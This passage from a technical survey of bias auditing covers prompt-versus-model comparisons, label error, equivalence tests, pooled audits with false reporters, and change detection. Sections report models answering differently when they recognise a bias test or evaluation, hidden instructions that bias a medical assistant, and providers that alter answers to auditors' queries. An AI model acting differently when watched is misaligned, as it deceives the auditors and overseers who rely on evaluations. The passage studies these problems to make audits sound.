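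Whether black-box access is enough depends on what the auditor wants to claim. A random sample of outputs is enough to estimate the average gap between two named groups in a fixed pool, and reading activations can't replace it. But Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can't guarantee that no input triggers a bias. Access to the model's internals could sometimes support that claim. If nothing in a model's activations distinguished men from women, the model couldn't treat them differently. A capable model's activations probably do distinguish them when a text says "she", so in practice internals are more useful for suggesting what to test. The case for wider access is strongest when the auditor wants to find the source of a bias.

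### Separating the prompt from the model

A product usually consists of a model and a system prompt, and often filters. If the developer also sells direct access to the model, the auditor can send the same texts to the product and to the same version of the model with the same settings but without the product's prompt. The gap between subgroups in the bare model's outputs comes from its training, and any difference between that gap and the product's comes from what the company added.

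Suppose an auditor measures flag rates for two groups in both systems, using 2,000 independent texts for each of the four cells.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 18% | 12% | 6 points |
| Bare model | 13% | 12% | 1 point |
| Change | 5 points | 0 points | 5 points |

The four variances add up, as they do for a simple gap:

(0.18 × 0.82 + 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.13 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 2,000 = 0.000236

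The square root is 0.0154, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.03. The gap therefore grows by 5 points, give or take 3, which chance is unlikely to explain. The bare model's gap is 1 point, give or take 2, so it is unclear whether training produced any gap.

Sending the same texts to both systems gives a more precise result for the same 8,000 queries. Suppose that of 2,000 texts about group A, the product alone flags 110 and the bare model alone flags 10. For group B, each system alone flags 20. The rates are the same as in the table, but only 160 of the 4,000 texts get different decisions, and the margin of error shrinks from 3 points to about 1.2. Comparing the average gaps of two separate audits would lose this added precision.

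A larger gap doesn't prove that the prompt mentions a group. A prompt that makes the model stricter with everyone could double flag rates of 6% and 4% to 12% and 8%, which widens the gap from 2 points to 4. In the example, group B's rate didn't change, so general strictness is a poor explanation. The prompt may also trigger an association the model learned in training. An instruction to protect "community standards" mentions no group, but the model may associate violations with one. The comparison measures how much the prompt adds to the gap in this model, and the same prompt might add nothing in another.

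The company's additions may include more than a prompt. If the auditor can obtain the prompt, they should give it to the bare model and measure the gap again. If the 6-point gap returns, the prompt is enough to produce it. If the gap stays at 1 point, the auditor should look at the filters or check whether the product runs the same version of the model.

A similar comparison could trace a bias to one stage of training. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the preferences for women and minorities may come from safety training that overcorrects, but say they have no direct evidence. Testing this would require versions of a model from before and after safety training that are otherwise identical, and few outsiders can get both for a commercial model.

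### When the bare model is unavailable

Some companies offer only the finished product. Suppose two medical assistants recommend low doses for Asian patients, one because its model was trained to do so, like those of Wang and colleagues, and the other because an ordinary model was given a hidden instruction to do so. If the two give the same answers to every question, the auditor can't distinguish them by querying. Real products may differ in small ways, for instance if one repeats part of its instructions, but the auditor can't count on that.

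An auditor can't establish the source of a bias by asking the product for its reasons or its prompt, because the product may refuse or invent an answer. In the 34 secret cases that the search detected among the biases injected into Gemma, the model followed the instruction but cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the flipped decisions. Reasoning that never mentions a group is therefore weak evidence against a biased prompt. To establish the source, the auditor needs the prompt itself, access to the model without its prompt, or training records.

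Even knowing the source of a bias doesn't establish that anyone intended it. A company can train on biased annotations without noticing, and a prompt can have an effect that its writer didn't foresee. The bias in the medical models was deliberate, but a model that absorbed the same shortcut from ordinary medical texts could give the same answers. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use "bias" for any systematic change in decisions and say that detecting an attribute's influence is not a finding of discrimination. Some attributes may be legitimate criteria, such as good English for certain jobs.

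Evidence of intent has to come from what people at the company knew and decided. Casper and colleagues argue that data sets and training details can help trace a risk to a deliberate choice, and that internal test reports show how a developer responded to a problem. If a pre-launch report recorded the 6-point gap and the company released the product unchanged, that would show the company knew about the gap, but not that it intended it.

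## Checking an audit against the true gap

Checking an audit's accuracy requires running it where the true gap is already known. But researchers use "true gap" for three quantities, and an audit can estimate one of them well and another badly.

### Three kinds of true gap

Researchers usually treat the gap over the whole audit pool as the true gap, as Hartmann and colleagues did when they tested BAFA on biographies. Comparing an estimate with this gap measures the error that comes from querying only part of the pool. It can't reveal errors in the labels, because the estimate and the full-pool gap use the same labels.

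An auditor can also check an audit against an injected bias of known size. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested ten models for stereotyping after giving them a sentence saying that common stereotypes are true. The English bias score rose in all ten models, but by only 0.013 on average, and the statistical test flagged only four of them. For the other six, the test may have been too weak, or the model may have mostly ignored the sentence. The study therefore relied mainly on an injected shift to check its test.

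The last kind is the gap an auditor would find if every label were correct. People affected by the model have the most reason to care about this gap, but nobody can look it up, and people disagree about the correct labels for toxicity.

An audit's total error has two parts:

estimate − gap with correct labels = (estimate − pool gap) + (pool gap − gap with correct labels)

More queries shrink the first bracket but not the second. Suppose an audit estimates a gap of 4 points, the same labels applied to the whole pool would give 3, and correct labels would give −2. The sampling error is only 1 point, but the labeling error is 5 points, enough to reverse which group the model appears to serve worse.

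### Four tests of agreement

The absolute error is the distance between the estimate and the true gap. Coverage is the share of audits whose interval contains the true gap. An auditor can also check whether the estimate has the correct sign and whether comparing it with the tolerance gives the correct verdict. These checks can give conflicting results. In the table, the true gap is 3 points and the tolerance is 5, so the model should pass.

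| | Estimate (95% interval) | Absolute error | Interval contains 3 | Correct sign | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 5.5 (4.5 to 6.5) | 2.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Second audit | −0.5 (−4.5 to 3.5) | 3.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

The first audit has the smaller error but fails a model that should pass. The second gives the correct verdict but identifies the wrong group.

Showing that a 95% interval covers the true gap 95% of the time, to within two percentage points, takes about 460 independent audits. If the whole pool has been scored, the auditor can simulate these audits on the stored answers without sending another query. Coverage is worth measuring because a method can have a small average error and poor coverage, as BAFA did on the biographies.

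An audit can report a violation that doesn't exist or miss one that does, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore treat limiting each error as a separate task. "Violation certification" keeps false reports of violations rare, which would suit a regulator about to impose a fine. "Sensitivity screening" keeps missed violations rare and would suit a company checking a model before launch.

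### An audit that found no gap

These checks matter most when an audit reports no disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reported such a result and then tested how reliable it was.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how 14 models judged requests for financial help under names that signalled race and gender. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some groups when they ranked requests side by side. If the same reversal occurs elsewhere, it could explain why hiring audits have contradicted each other.

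Vohra and Ravikiran looked for disparities by gender and race in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each domain, they took 12 profiles without names from *AgentFairBench*, a public benchmark, and combined each profile with 40 names, five signalling each combination of gender and race (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian). They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four.

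In the main ranking test, the four applications differed in quality as well as in name, so the request didn't look like a bias test. Each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list.

The plan contained 36 comparisons. In each domain and format, it compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men. None was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The reversal didn't appear either. For Black applicants in hiring, the difference between the rating and ranking results was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

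Some of the 36 gaps may still be nonzero. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' in hiring (interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074). The lending interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, just above the 0.0014 threshold that the correction sets for the strongest of 36 results. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the ratings fit a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants, about half the 0.090 points that Lukk found. The advantage may also depend on the models' settings. When two of the models repeated the hiring ratings with reasoning switched on, the advantage fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

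### Could the audit have detected a gap?

To test their method, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and tried to recover them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

Each interval contains the planted size, but the first two also contain zero. The largest ranking penalty Lukk found was 0.067 positions. The audit could therefore detect large disparities, but the planted ones give little assurance that it could detect one of the size in dispute, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge.

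Recovering a planted disparity also doesn't show that the models associated the names with a race, and Vohra and Ravikiran didn't measure whether they did. *AgentFairBench* checked this for its own names. Four models and a panel of ten people identified the intended race of every name.

#### Detection floors

A detection floor is the smallest true gap that an audit has a good chance of detecting, usually 80%. It depends on the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate:

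detection floor = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The ranking results had these floors, in list positions.

| Rankings | Standard error | Detection floor |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, original data | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| Hiring, with extra data | 0.027 | 0.074 |
| Lending | 0.047 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.083 | 0.232 |

A penalty of 0.067 positions is below every floor in the table, so even the enlarged hiring audit had slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting it. The ratings were more sensitive, with floors of 0.064 points in hiring, 0.042 in lending and 0.026 in triage, all below the 0.090 that Lukk reported.

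A noise floor must use the same statistic as the result it is compared with. *AgentFairBench* reports that its first draft mistakenly compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. If the noise follows a bell curve, the six-group spread is on average about 2.25 times as large as that difference, even when the groups don't differ at all. The draft reported a ratio of 2.4 as substantial disparity. Of 40 combinations of model, domain and prompt, 32 were above the noise floor under the mistaken comparison and 10 under the corrected one.

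#### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test looks for evidence that the gap isn't zero. Finding none doesn't show that the gap is small, because with few enough texts the test can't detect any gap, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes the opposite problem, where enough data makes a trivially small gap significant and a model fails even though its gap is well within the tolerance.

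An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as a margin chosen in advance. The model passes only if the auditor can reject a gap that large in both directions. To check this, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and sees whether all of it lies between minus the margin and the margin. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

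Vohra and Ravikiran used a margin of 0.067 positions. The original 150 sets of hiring applications were too few to pass, so they added 600 more. The combined estimate for Black compared with white applicants was 0.008 positions:

0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to 0.052

The interval lies inside the margin, so the null result is firm for hiring rankings. The detection floor of 0.074 doesn't contradict this, because it describes what could be expected to be detectable before anyone saw the data, while the interval is calculated from the data.

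The 90% interval extends about 0.077 positions (1.645 × 0.047) either side of the estimate for lending and about 0.137 for triage. Both distances are larger than the margin, so even an estimate of zero would have failed the test. The audit could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's in either domain. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an audit would need roughly 630 sets of applications in lending and 2,000 in triage to have an 80% chance of passing a perfectly fair model.

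The hiring result has limits too. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate. They also changed the statistical model, and the new one gave a narrower interval on the original data (−0.09 to 0.13, compared with −0.15 to 0.20), so the extra applications account for only part of the gain in precision. Most importantly, the equivalence test compares Black and white applicants, but its margin comes from the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The test therefore doesn't rule out a penalty for Asian applicants, the group that had one in Lukk's study.

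An auditor with a tolerance for the gap can use the same interval to give one of three verdicts. The model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses a limit of the tolerance, the auditor should report that the audit was inconclusive.

### Gaps that come from the test

Applications at the top of the list gained 0.11 places in the rankings (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so list position mattered about as much as race or gender, and possibly more. List position didn't bias the comparison between groups, because each race appeared equally often in each position. An auditor who always listed white applicants first could create a gap of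 about 0.1 places in a model that doesn't use race.

Unequal applications can create a much larger false gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instructions, Black applicants' scores appeared to fall 0.32 points below white applicants' under one of the new versions. The schedule for this side test had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones with white names averaged 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under both wordings, the gap changed by −0.01 points.

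#### Tests that models recognise

A model may respond more carefully when it detects a bias test than it would to a real user. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the average racial disparity was $36. When the requests also described different situations, the average disparity was $121.

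But equal treatment in an obvious test doesn't prove that a model is hiding a preference. In the rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran, the models gave tied ranks to every set of four applications that differed only in race, and to every set that differed only in a trivial detail such as a hobby. The instructions allowed ties, and identical qualifications are a good reason to give one. Such a test can't measure a preference in either direction, so all the ranking estimates come from the disguised sets.

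How the auditor asks strongly affects how often models recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for, first with a list of possible purposes and then as an open question.

| Type of request | Chose "bias test" from the list | Described a bias test in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, different races | 100% | 89% |
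| Same application, different hobbies or similar details | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, same race and gender | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no demographic comparison, so the 74% are false alarms, probably prompted by the list itself. The answers to the open question are more believable, and they suggest that disguise works. When applications were sent one at a time, no model described a bias test unprompted. This is encouraging for audits that send single comments or biographies, although a model's description of a request may not reveal everything that influenced its answer.

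Recognizing a test can also change a model's answers outside demographic audits. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, and the bias fell greatly when the prompt said it was part of an evaluation. Without that statement, most of the models rarely mentioned being tested. An auditor can run the same check by adding such a sentence to part of the sample. If the gap shrinks, the auditor should avoid anything that makes the audit's purpose obvious.

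### How wrong labels create or hide a gap

Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments about a group are toxic and 800 are harmless. A model catches 90% of the toxic ones (180) and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones (40). The annotators mistakenly mark 80 of the harmless comments as toxic, so the audit counts 280 comments as toxic and 720 as harmless.

If the model treats those 80 like any other harmless comments, it flags four of them. The audit's measured catch rate is then 184 of 280, or about 66%. If the model has instead learned the annotators' mistake, it flags all 80, plus 5% of the other 720. It therefore wrongly flags 116 of the 800 harmless comments, or 14.5%, but the audit records only 36 errors in 720.

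| | Model judges the 80 correctly as often as other comments | Model copies the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Real true-positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| Measured true-positive rate | 65.7% | 92.9% |
| Real false-positive rate | 5% | 14.5% |
| Measured false-positive rate | 5% | 5% |

Suppose an audit compares this group with another whose labels are all correct, and for which the model actually catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%. In the first column, the audit reports a 24-point gap in true-positive rates that doesn't exist. In the second, it misses a real 9.5-point gap in false-positive rates and makes the model look slightly better for the group on which it performs worse.

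Rereading the model's apparent mistakes, as the team that audited five commercial moderation services did, would uncover the problem in the first column but not the second. When the model repeats an annotator's error, its answer matches the label, so the comment is not reread. An auditor should therefore recheck a random sample of each group's labels, including those the model agrees with.

Even random labelling mistakes at the same rate in every group can create an apparent gap. In CivilComments, 13.7% of comments that mention women are toxic, compared with 28.4% of those that mention gay people. If these shares are correct and annotators mislabel a random 10% of each group's comments, about 41% of the comments labelled toxic would be harmless for women, compared with 22% for gay people, because a larger share of the comments that mention women are harmless and can be mislabelled as toxic.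 A model that catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones in both groups would then appear to catch 55% of toxic comments for women and 71% for gay people.

The AUC is affected too. With a and b as the shares of wrong labels among the texts labelled toxic and harmless,

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (real AUC − 0.5)

A real AUC of 0.95 in both groups would appear as about 0.76 for women and 0.83 for gay people. The formula assumes the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the model's scores. If annotators and the model tend to get the same comments wrong, the distortion will be different.

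In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped up to 30% of test labels, leaving the model unchanged, to test how label errors affect measured calibration error, which is how far a model's stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. On one task, predicting income, flipping 10% of the labels changed calibration error by at least 20%. In every dataset, the change was larger for the smallest group than for the largest. They attribute this to group size, but differences in the groups' shares of positive labels may also contribute.

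### Whose toxicity labels count

The calculations above assume that each comment has a correct label, but whether a comment counts as toxic often depends on who rates it. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings for *ModelCitizens*, covering 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. In 27.5% of cases, members and outsiders disagreed about whether the post was toxic.

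Outsiders more often saw harm where members of the group saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. Some of the 27.5% is ordinary disagreement. Agreement between individual annotators was fairly low (0.30 to 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so two panels of three from the same group would also differ on many posts. But members' and outsiders' ratings still differed by more than chance would explain.

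Suvarna and colleagues treat the group's own ratings as correct. By that standard, OpenAI's moderation service was right on 73.8% of the test posts about women but only 53.5% of those about Black people. The test set averages about 84 posts per group, so this 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. They also trained the same model on three sets of labels. It agreed with group members on 75.2% of posts when trained on members' labels, 74.9% when trained on everyone's labels combined, and 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels. Most of the benefit came from including group members at all, since the first two results differ by only about two posts out of 669.

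Outsiders do not always overreact. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) analysed ratings by 16,221 Americans of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Judging the same comments, women wanted to remove 33% and men 30%. The figure was 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post about a group would be toxic to that group, while Chen and Lee asked whether a site should remove comments on any subject.

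Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators and measured how much each team's decisions reduced the toxicity perceived by each group. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. With teams that matched the US population, the reduction was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. With teams that matched the gender, age and education of Reddit's moderators, it was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. Changing only the makeup of the team therefore reversed which gender was better protected. Representative teams didn't equalise protection for everyone, since Black respondents saw reductions of only 10.6% to 13.5% under all four realistic teams.

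A benchmark that keeps only the majority label hides disagreement between annotators. If the individual ratings are available, an auditor can calculate the gap separately with labels from group members, from outsiders and from everyone. A gap that keeps its direction under all three is much stronger evidence of a disparity than one that appears under only one. But demographic categories won't explain all the disagreement. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that annotators' gender and race significantly affected labels in four toxicity and hate speech datasets, but that no possible grouping of annotators could explain some of the disagreement.

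Replacing the annotators with a language model doesn't avoid the problem. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that models apply different thresholds for hatefulness depending on which group a comment targets. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 were the most sensitive to the target. An auditor who used such a model to produce labels would build its disparity into the ground truth.

### Whether benchmark gaps predict gaps in use

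Even a gap measured accurately with good labels describes only the audit's task. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) used the same three bias metrics to compare short artificial tests of gender bias with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users of a product, and writing exercises for people learning English. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three artificial tests but in only two of the nine realistic comparisons, fewer than the three expected from choosing at random. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a result on bedtime stories didn't predict the result on language exercises.

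The study covered seven models, all now old, and only one type of bias. The more recent *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two fairness benchmarks. It presented the same questions in 22 formats, changing details such as whether the answer choices had letters or numbers, and ran each format five times. For a typical model and category, the format explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in the score, depending on the metric, compared with about 19% expected from chance alone with this design.

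These percentages each describe variation within one model, so they don't show that format matters more than the choice of model. But changing the format also changed the models' rankings, sometimes moving a model from first to last. On questions about physical appearance, GLM 4.7 Flash scored from 0.122 to −0.002 depending on the format, on a scale from −1 to 1. The negative score is practically zero, so the format determined whether the model seemed biased.

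Some evidence links bias in a model's associations to bias in its decisions. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that training models to lose gender stereotypes can make their later decisions fairer. This supports reducing stereotypes as a remedy, but it doesn't show that a benchmark score can predict the size of a gap in a product.

A result may also no longer hold when the model changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between older and newer generations. To measure the gap on a particular site, an auditor should therefore test the current version of the model with the site's own prompt and answer format, on texts like those the site handles.

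## Audits shared by several parties, and unreliable answers

Outsiders have difficulty getting texts like those a platform handles. A hospital has its own patients' records, an employer has its own job applications, and a campaign group has the comments its members report. Each collection covers only part of the population the model serves, and privacy law often stops the owners from sharing it. *P2NIA* (2025) calls the resulting error "population bias" and proposes a scheme in which the platform helps the auditor correct it. Auditors who don't want to depend on the platform can combine their own results.

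### Pooling counts without sharing texts

The flag rate gap requires only four numbers from each auditor: how many texts about group A they sent, how many of those the model flagged, and the same two numbers for group B. In the method of Biswas and colleagues, auditors exchange these counts and keep the texts to themselves. Adding up the counts gives

pooled gap = (all flagged texts about A / all texts about A) − (all flagged texts about B / all texts about B)

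This is exactly the gap that one auditor holding all the texts would find. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps can give a very different answer, for example when one auditor has comments from a local news site and another has comments from a heated political forum.

| | Comments about A | Flagged | Comments about B | Flagged | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News site | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 5 (5%) | 5 points |
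| Political forum | 100 | 50 (50%) | 900 | 405 (45%) | 5 points |
| Both together | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 1,000 | 410 (41%) | −27 points |

Each auditor finds that the model flags comments about A more often than comments about B, and averaging their gaps gives the same result. Summing their counts reverses it, with comments about B flagged far more often. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens here because most comments about B come from the forum, where the model often flags comments about both groups.

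Both results are correct. The pooled gap measures the difference in how often each group's comments are removed across the two sites. The 5-point gaps compare comments from the same site, so they are better evidence of how the model treats each group. Auditors can publish both without revealing any texts.

Pooling also works only with the right mix of texts. Biswas and colleagues had each auditor draw 300 texts per round from its own collection, with repeats allowed, so that a small collection counted as much as a large one. In the audit of comments about Christians and Muslims, the estimate settled at −0.157 instead of −0.228, although every auditor was honest. It reached −0.228 when auditors used each text exactly once. Even then, the result describes only the auditors' combined texts, so it can't account for parts of the population whose comments no auditor has.

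Auditors with ground-truth labels can pool error rates in the same way by counting truly positive and truly negative texts separately. Pooling an AUC requires more detailed counts, because the pooled AUC also compares one auditor's toxic texts with another's harmless ones. If the model scores texts in whole numbers from 0 to 100, each auditor can report how many toxic and harmless texts about each group received each score, and those counts are enough to calculate the pooled AUC.

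Counts reveal less than texts, but they can still reveal information about one person. If a hospital adds one patient from a group between two reports, the change in its counts shows the model's decision about that patient. Where this matters, Biswas and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the counts or combining them under encryption.

### How far single auditors' estimates scatter

Biswas and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to classify 182,172 CivilComments texts as toxic or not. It flagged 20.8% of the 39,688 comments about Christians as toxic and 43.6% of the 17,622 about Muslims, a gap of −0.228. They also compared comments about Christians with those about Jewish people (an absolute gap of 0.190) and comments about Black people with those about white people (0.060). Their three other cases were the Llama audits of nurses, physicians and teachers by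 job sector. With a tolerance of 0.05, the audited model should fail in all six cases.

They then divided the texts about Christians and Muslims among 20 simulated auditors. When the auditors' collections were nearly alike, the middle 90% of their individual estimates covered a range of 0.14. When the collections were very different, the range was 1.81. A flag rate gap can only lie between −1 and 1, so an auditor in the second case could get almost any possible value, and many found a gap in the wrong direction.

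The figure of 1.81 is an extreme case because the team divided the texts by group and by whether the model flagged them, so one auditor could receive mostly flagged comments about Muslims and another mostly unflagged ones. Real collections differ by source and subject, which affects flag rates less directly. The experiment shows that a single auditor can be badly wrong, but it doesn't measure how wrong a typical hospital or campaign group would be.

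### When some of the reports are false

Auditors can't check each other's counts without seeing the texts, so a few who invent theirs, perhaps because they work for the provider, can make an unfair model look fair. Their reports may not stand out, since honest auditors with unusual texts also report unusual numbers. Taking the median of the reports or dropping the most extreme ones is a poor defence because it discards the reports of honest auditors whose texts nobody else has.

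Biswas and colleagues propose a protocol, Auditopus, that compares each auditor's reports with that auditor's own earlier ones. In each round of the audit, every auditor queries the model on 300 randomly chosen texts and sends updated counts. An honest auditor's new counts should resemble the old ones, because both come from the same collection of texts. An auditor who keeps adjusting invented counts to cancel out everyone else's results will eventually report counts that are inconsistent with their own earlier ones.

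The recipient checks the share of new texts that are about group A, the flag rate for A and the flag rate for B. For each, they work out how many standard deviations the new figure lies from what the sender's history predicts. The largest of the three, capped at 8, is the suspicion score S, and the new counts receive a weight of

1 / (1 + S)²

Suppose an auditor has reported a flag rate of 20% for group A and now adds 150 texts about A. The expected number of flagged texts is 30, with a standard deviation of √(150 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 4.9. If the auditor reports 35 flagged texts and the other two checks show smaller deviations, S is about 1 and the counts keep about a quarter of their weight. A report of 90 is 12 standard deviations above the expected number, so S is 8 and the weight falls to 1/81.

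The table averages results over runs with 20 honest auditors and 1 to 19 false reporters. "Wrongly passed" is the share of runs in which the unfair model passed.

| Method | Bias in Bios: error | Bias in Bios: wrongly passed | CivilComments: error | CivilComments: wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.158 | 97% | 0.156 | 97% |
| Median | 0.135 | 24% | 0.180 | 48% |
| Dropping the extremes | 0.090 | 41% | 0.171 | 59% |
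| Auditopus | 0.034 | 3% | 0.034 | 26% |

Auditopus cut the average error by 78% on both datasets. In the four cases with larger gaps, the model never passed, even when 19 of the 39 participants were lying.

All of the failures came from the two cases with gaps close to the tolerance. The gap between comments about Black and white people was 0.060, one percentage point outside the tolerance. The model passed in 78% of the runs with false reporters and in half of the runs without them. Honest auditors' reports get less weight whenever their counts vary by chance, as in the report of 35, and here that shifted the estimate by about one percentage point. "Inconclusive" would be the sensible verdict for a gap this close to the tolerance, but the protocol allows only "fair" or "unfair".

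Biswas and colleagues also assume that false reporters don't coordinate, which is a strong assumption because people working for the same provider have an obvious reason to coordinate. The experiments include only liars who adapt their numbers each round. Someone who told the same lie throughout would look consistent, though Biswas and colleagues argue that such a liar couldn't respond to the honest reports. Because the audited model was unfair in all six cases, the experiments also don't show whether the defence would protect a fair model from rivals who wanted it to fail.

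### When the model changes without notice

Honest auditors can still get misleading results if the model changes while they are querying it, or soon afterwards. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* how large such changes can be. In February 2023, they used Perspective API to rescore about 100,000 text openings that other researchers had scored with it by September 2020. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46% (the paper gives 49%).

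They also rescored the outputs of 37 language models from HELM, a public benchmark that was about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking, one from 35th to 23rd place. GPT-3's toxicity score on toxic prompts, for example, fell from 0.75 to 0.62 solely because the scorer had changed (Pozzobon, 2023).

A change to the model during an audit can create a false gap between groups. Suppose an update lowers a model's flag rate from 12% to 9% for both groups. An auditor who queried all the comments about group A before the update and all those about group B after it would report a gap of 3 percentage points that never existed. Sending the texts in random order, with the groups mixed, largely prevents this and requires no extra queries.

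#### How often models change

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, which are the addresses where providers offer particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each active endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers answered the team's questions about earlier suspected changes, but neither would give details.

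At GPT-4.1 prices, this monitoring costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year. But it requires endpoints that return probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model from its text output alone. They look for prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so the model's answers vary even at a temperature of 0. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. They found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had started sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many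 parameters.

#### Records and control queries

The Together AI case shows why a version name isn't enough. An auditor should also record the provider, the date and time of each query, the full prompt, the settings and the raw answer. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the outputs and the dates of scoring so that others can rescore them.

They also recommend a control set, a fixed group of texts that the auditor sends again at intervals. The cheap monitoring methods reveal that something has changed, but not whether the gap has. A control set drawn from the audit pool can measure this quite precisely, because it compares the model's answers on the same texts. Suppose it has 1,000 comments about each group and the model changes its verdict on 3% of them. The margin of error for the change in the gap is then at most

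1.96 × √(0.03 / 1,000 + 0.03 / 1,000) = 0.015

or 1.5 points. With new texts each time and flag rates of about 10%, it would be 3.7 points. The auditor should run the control set twice at the start to see how many verdicts change by chance.

An auditor can also monitor text that a product already generates. *You've Changed* (2025) applies a standard statistical test to text collected at different times, and reports that the test can detect changes caused by even subtle prompt injection, where someone inserts instructions into the model's input.

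### When a provider treats auditors differently

A provider could also deliberately give auditors different answers from those its users receive, whereas a model that recognises a test may change its answers without anyone intending it. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam ads in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted the ads it found. A language model provider that can identify an auditor's queries could similarly change the model's answers to them.

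It may not take many altered answers. Godinot and colleagues show that a provider must change at least

(true gap − tolerance) × number of texts in the smaller group

With 200 texts per group and a gap one point over the tolerance, changing two of the 400 answers is enough to conceal the excess. Larger samples, especially of the smaller group, make concealment harder.

#### Checking answers against private labels

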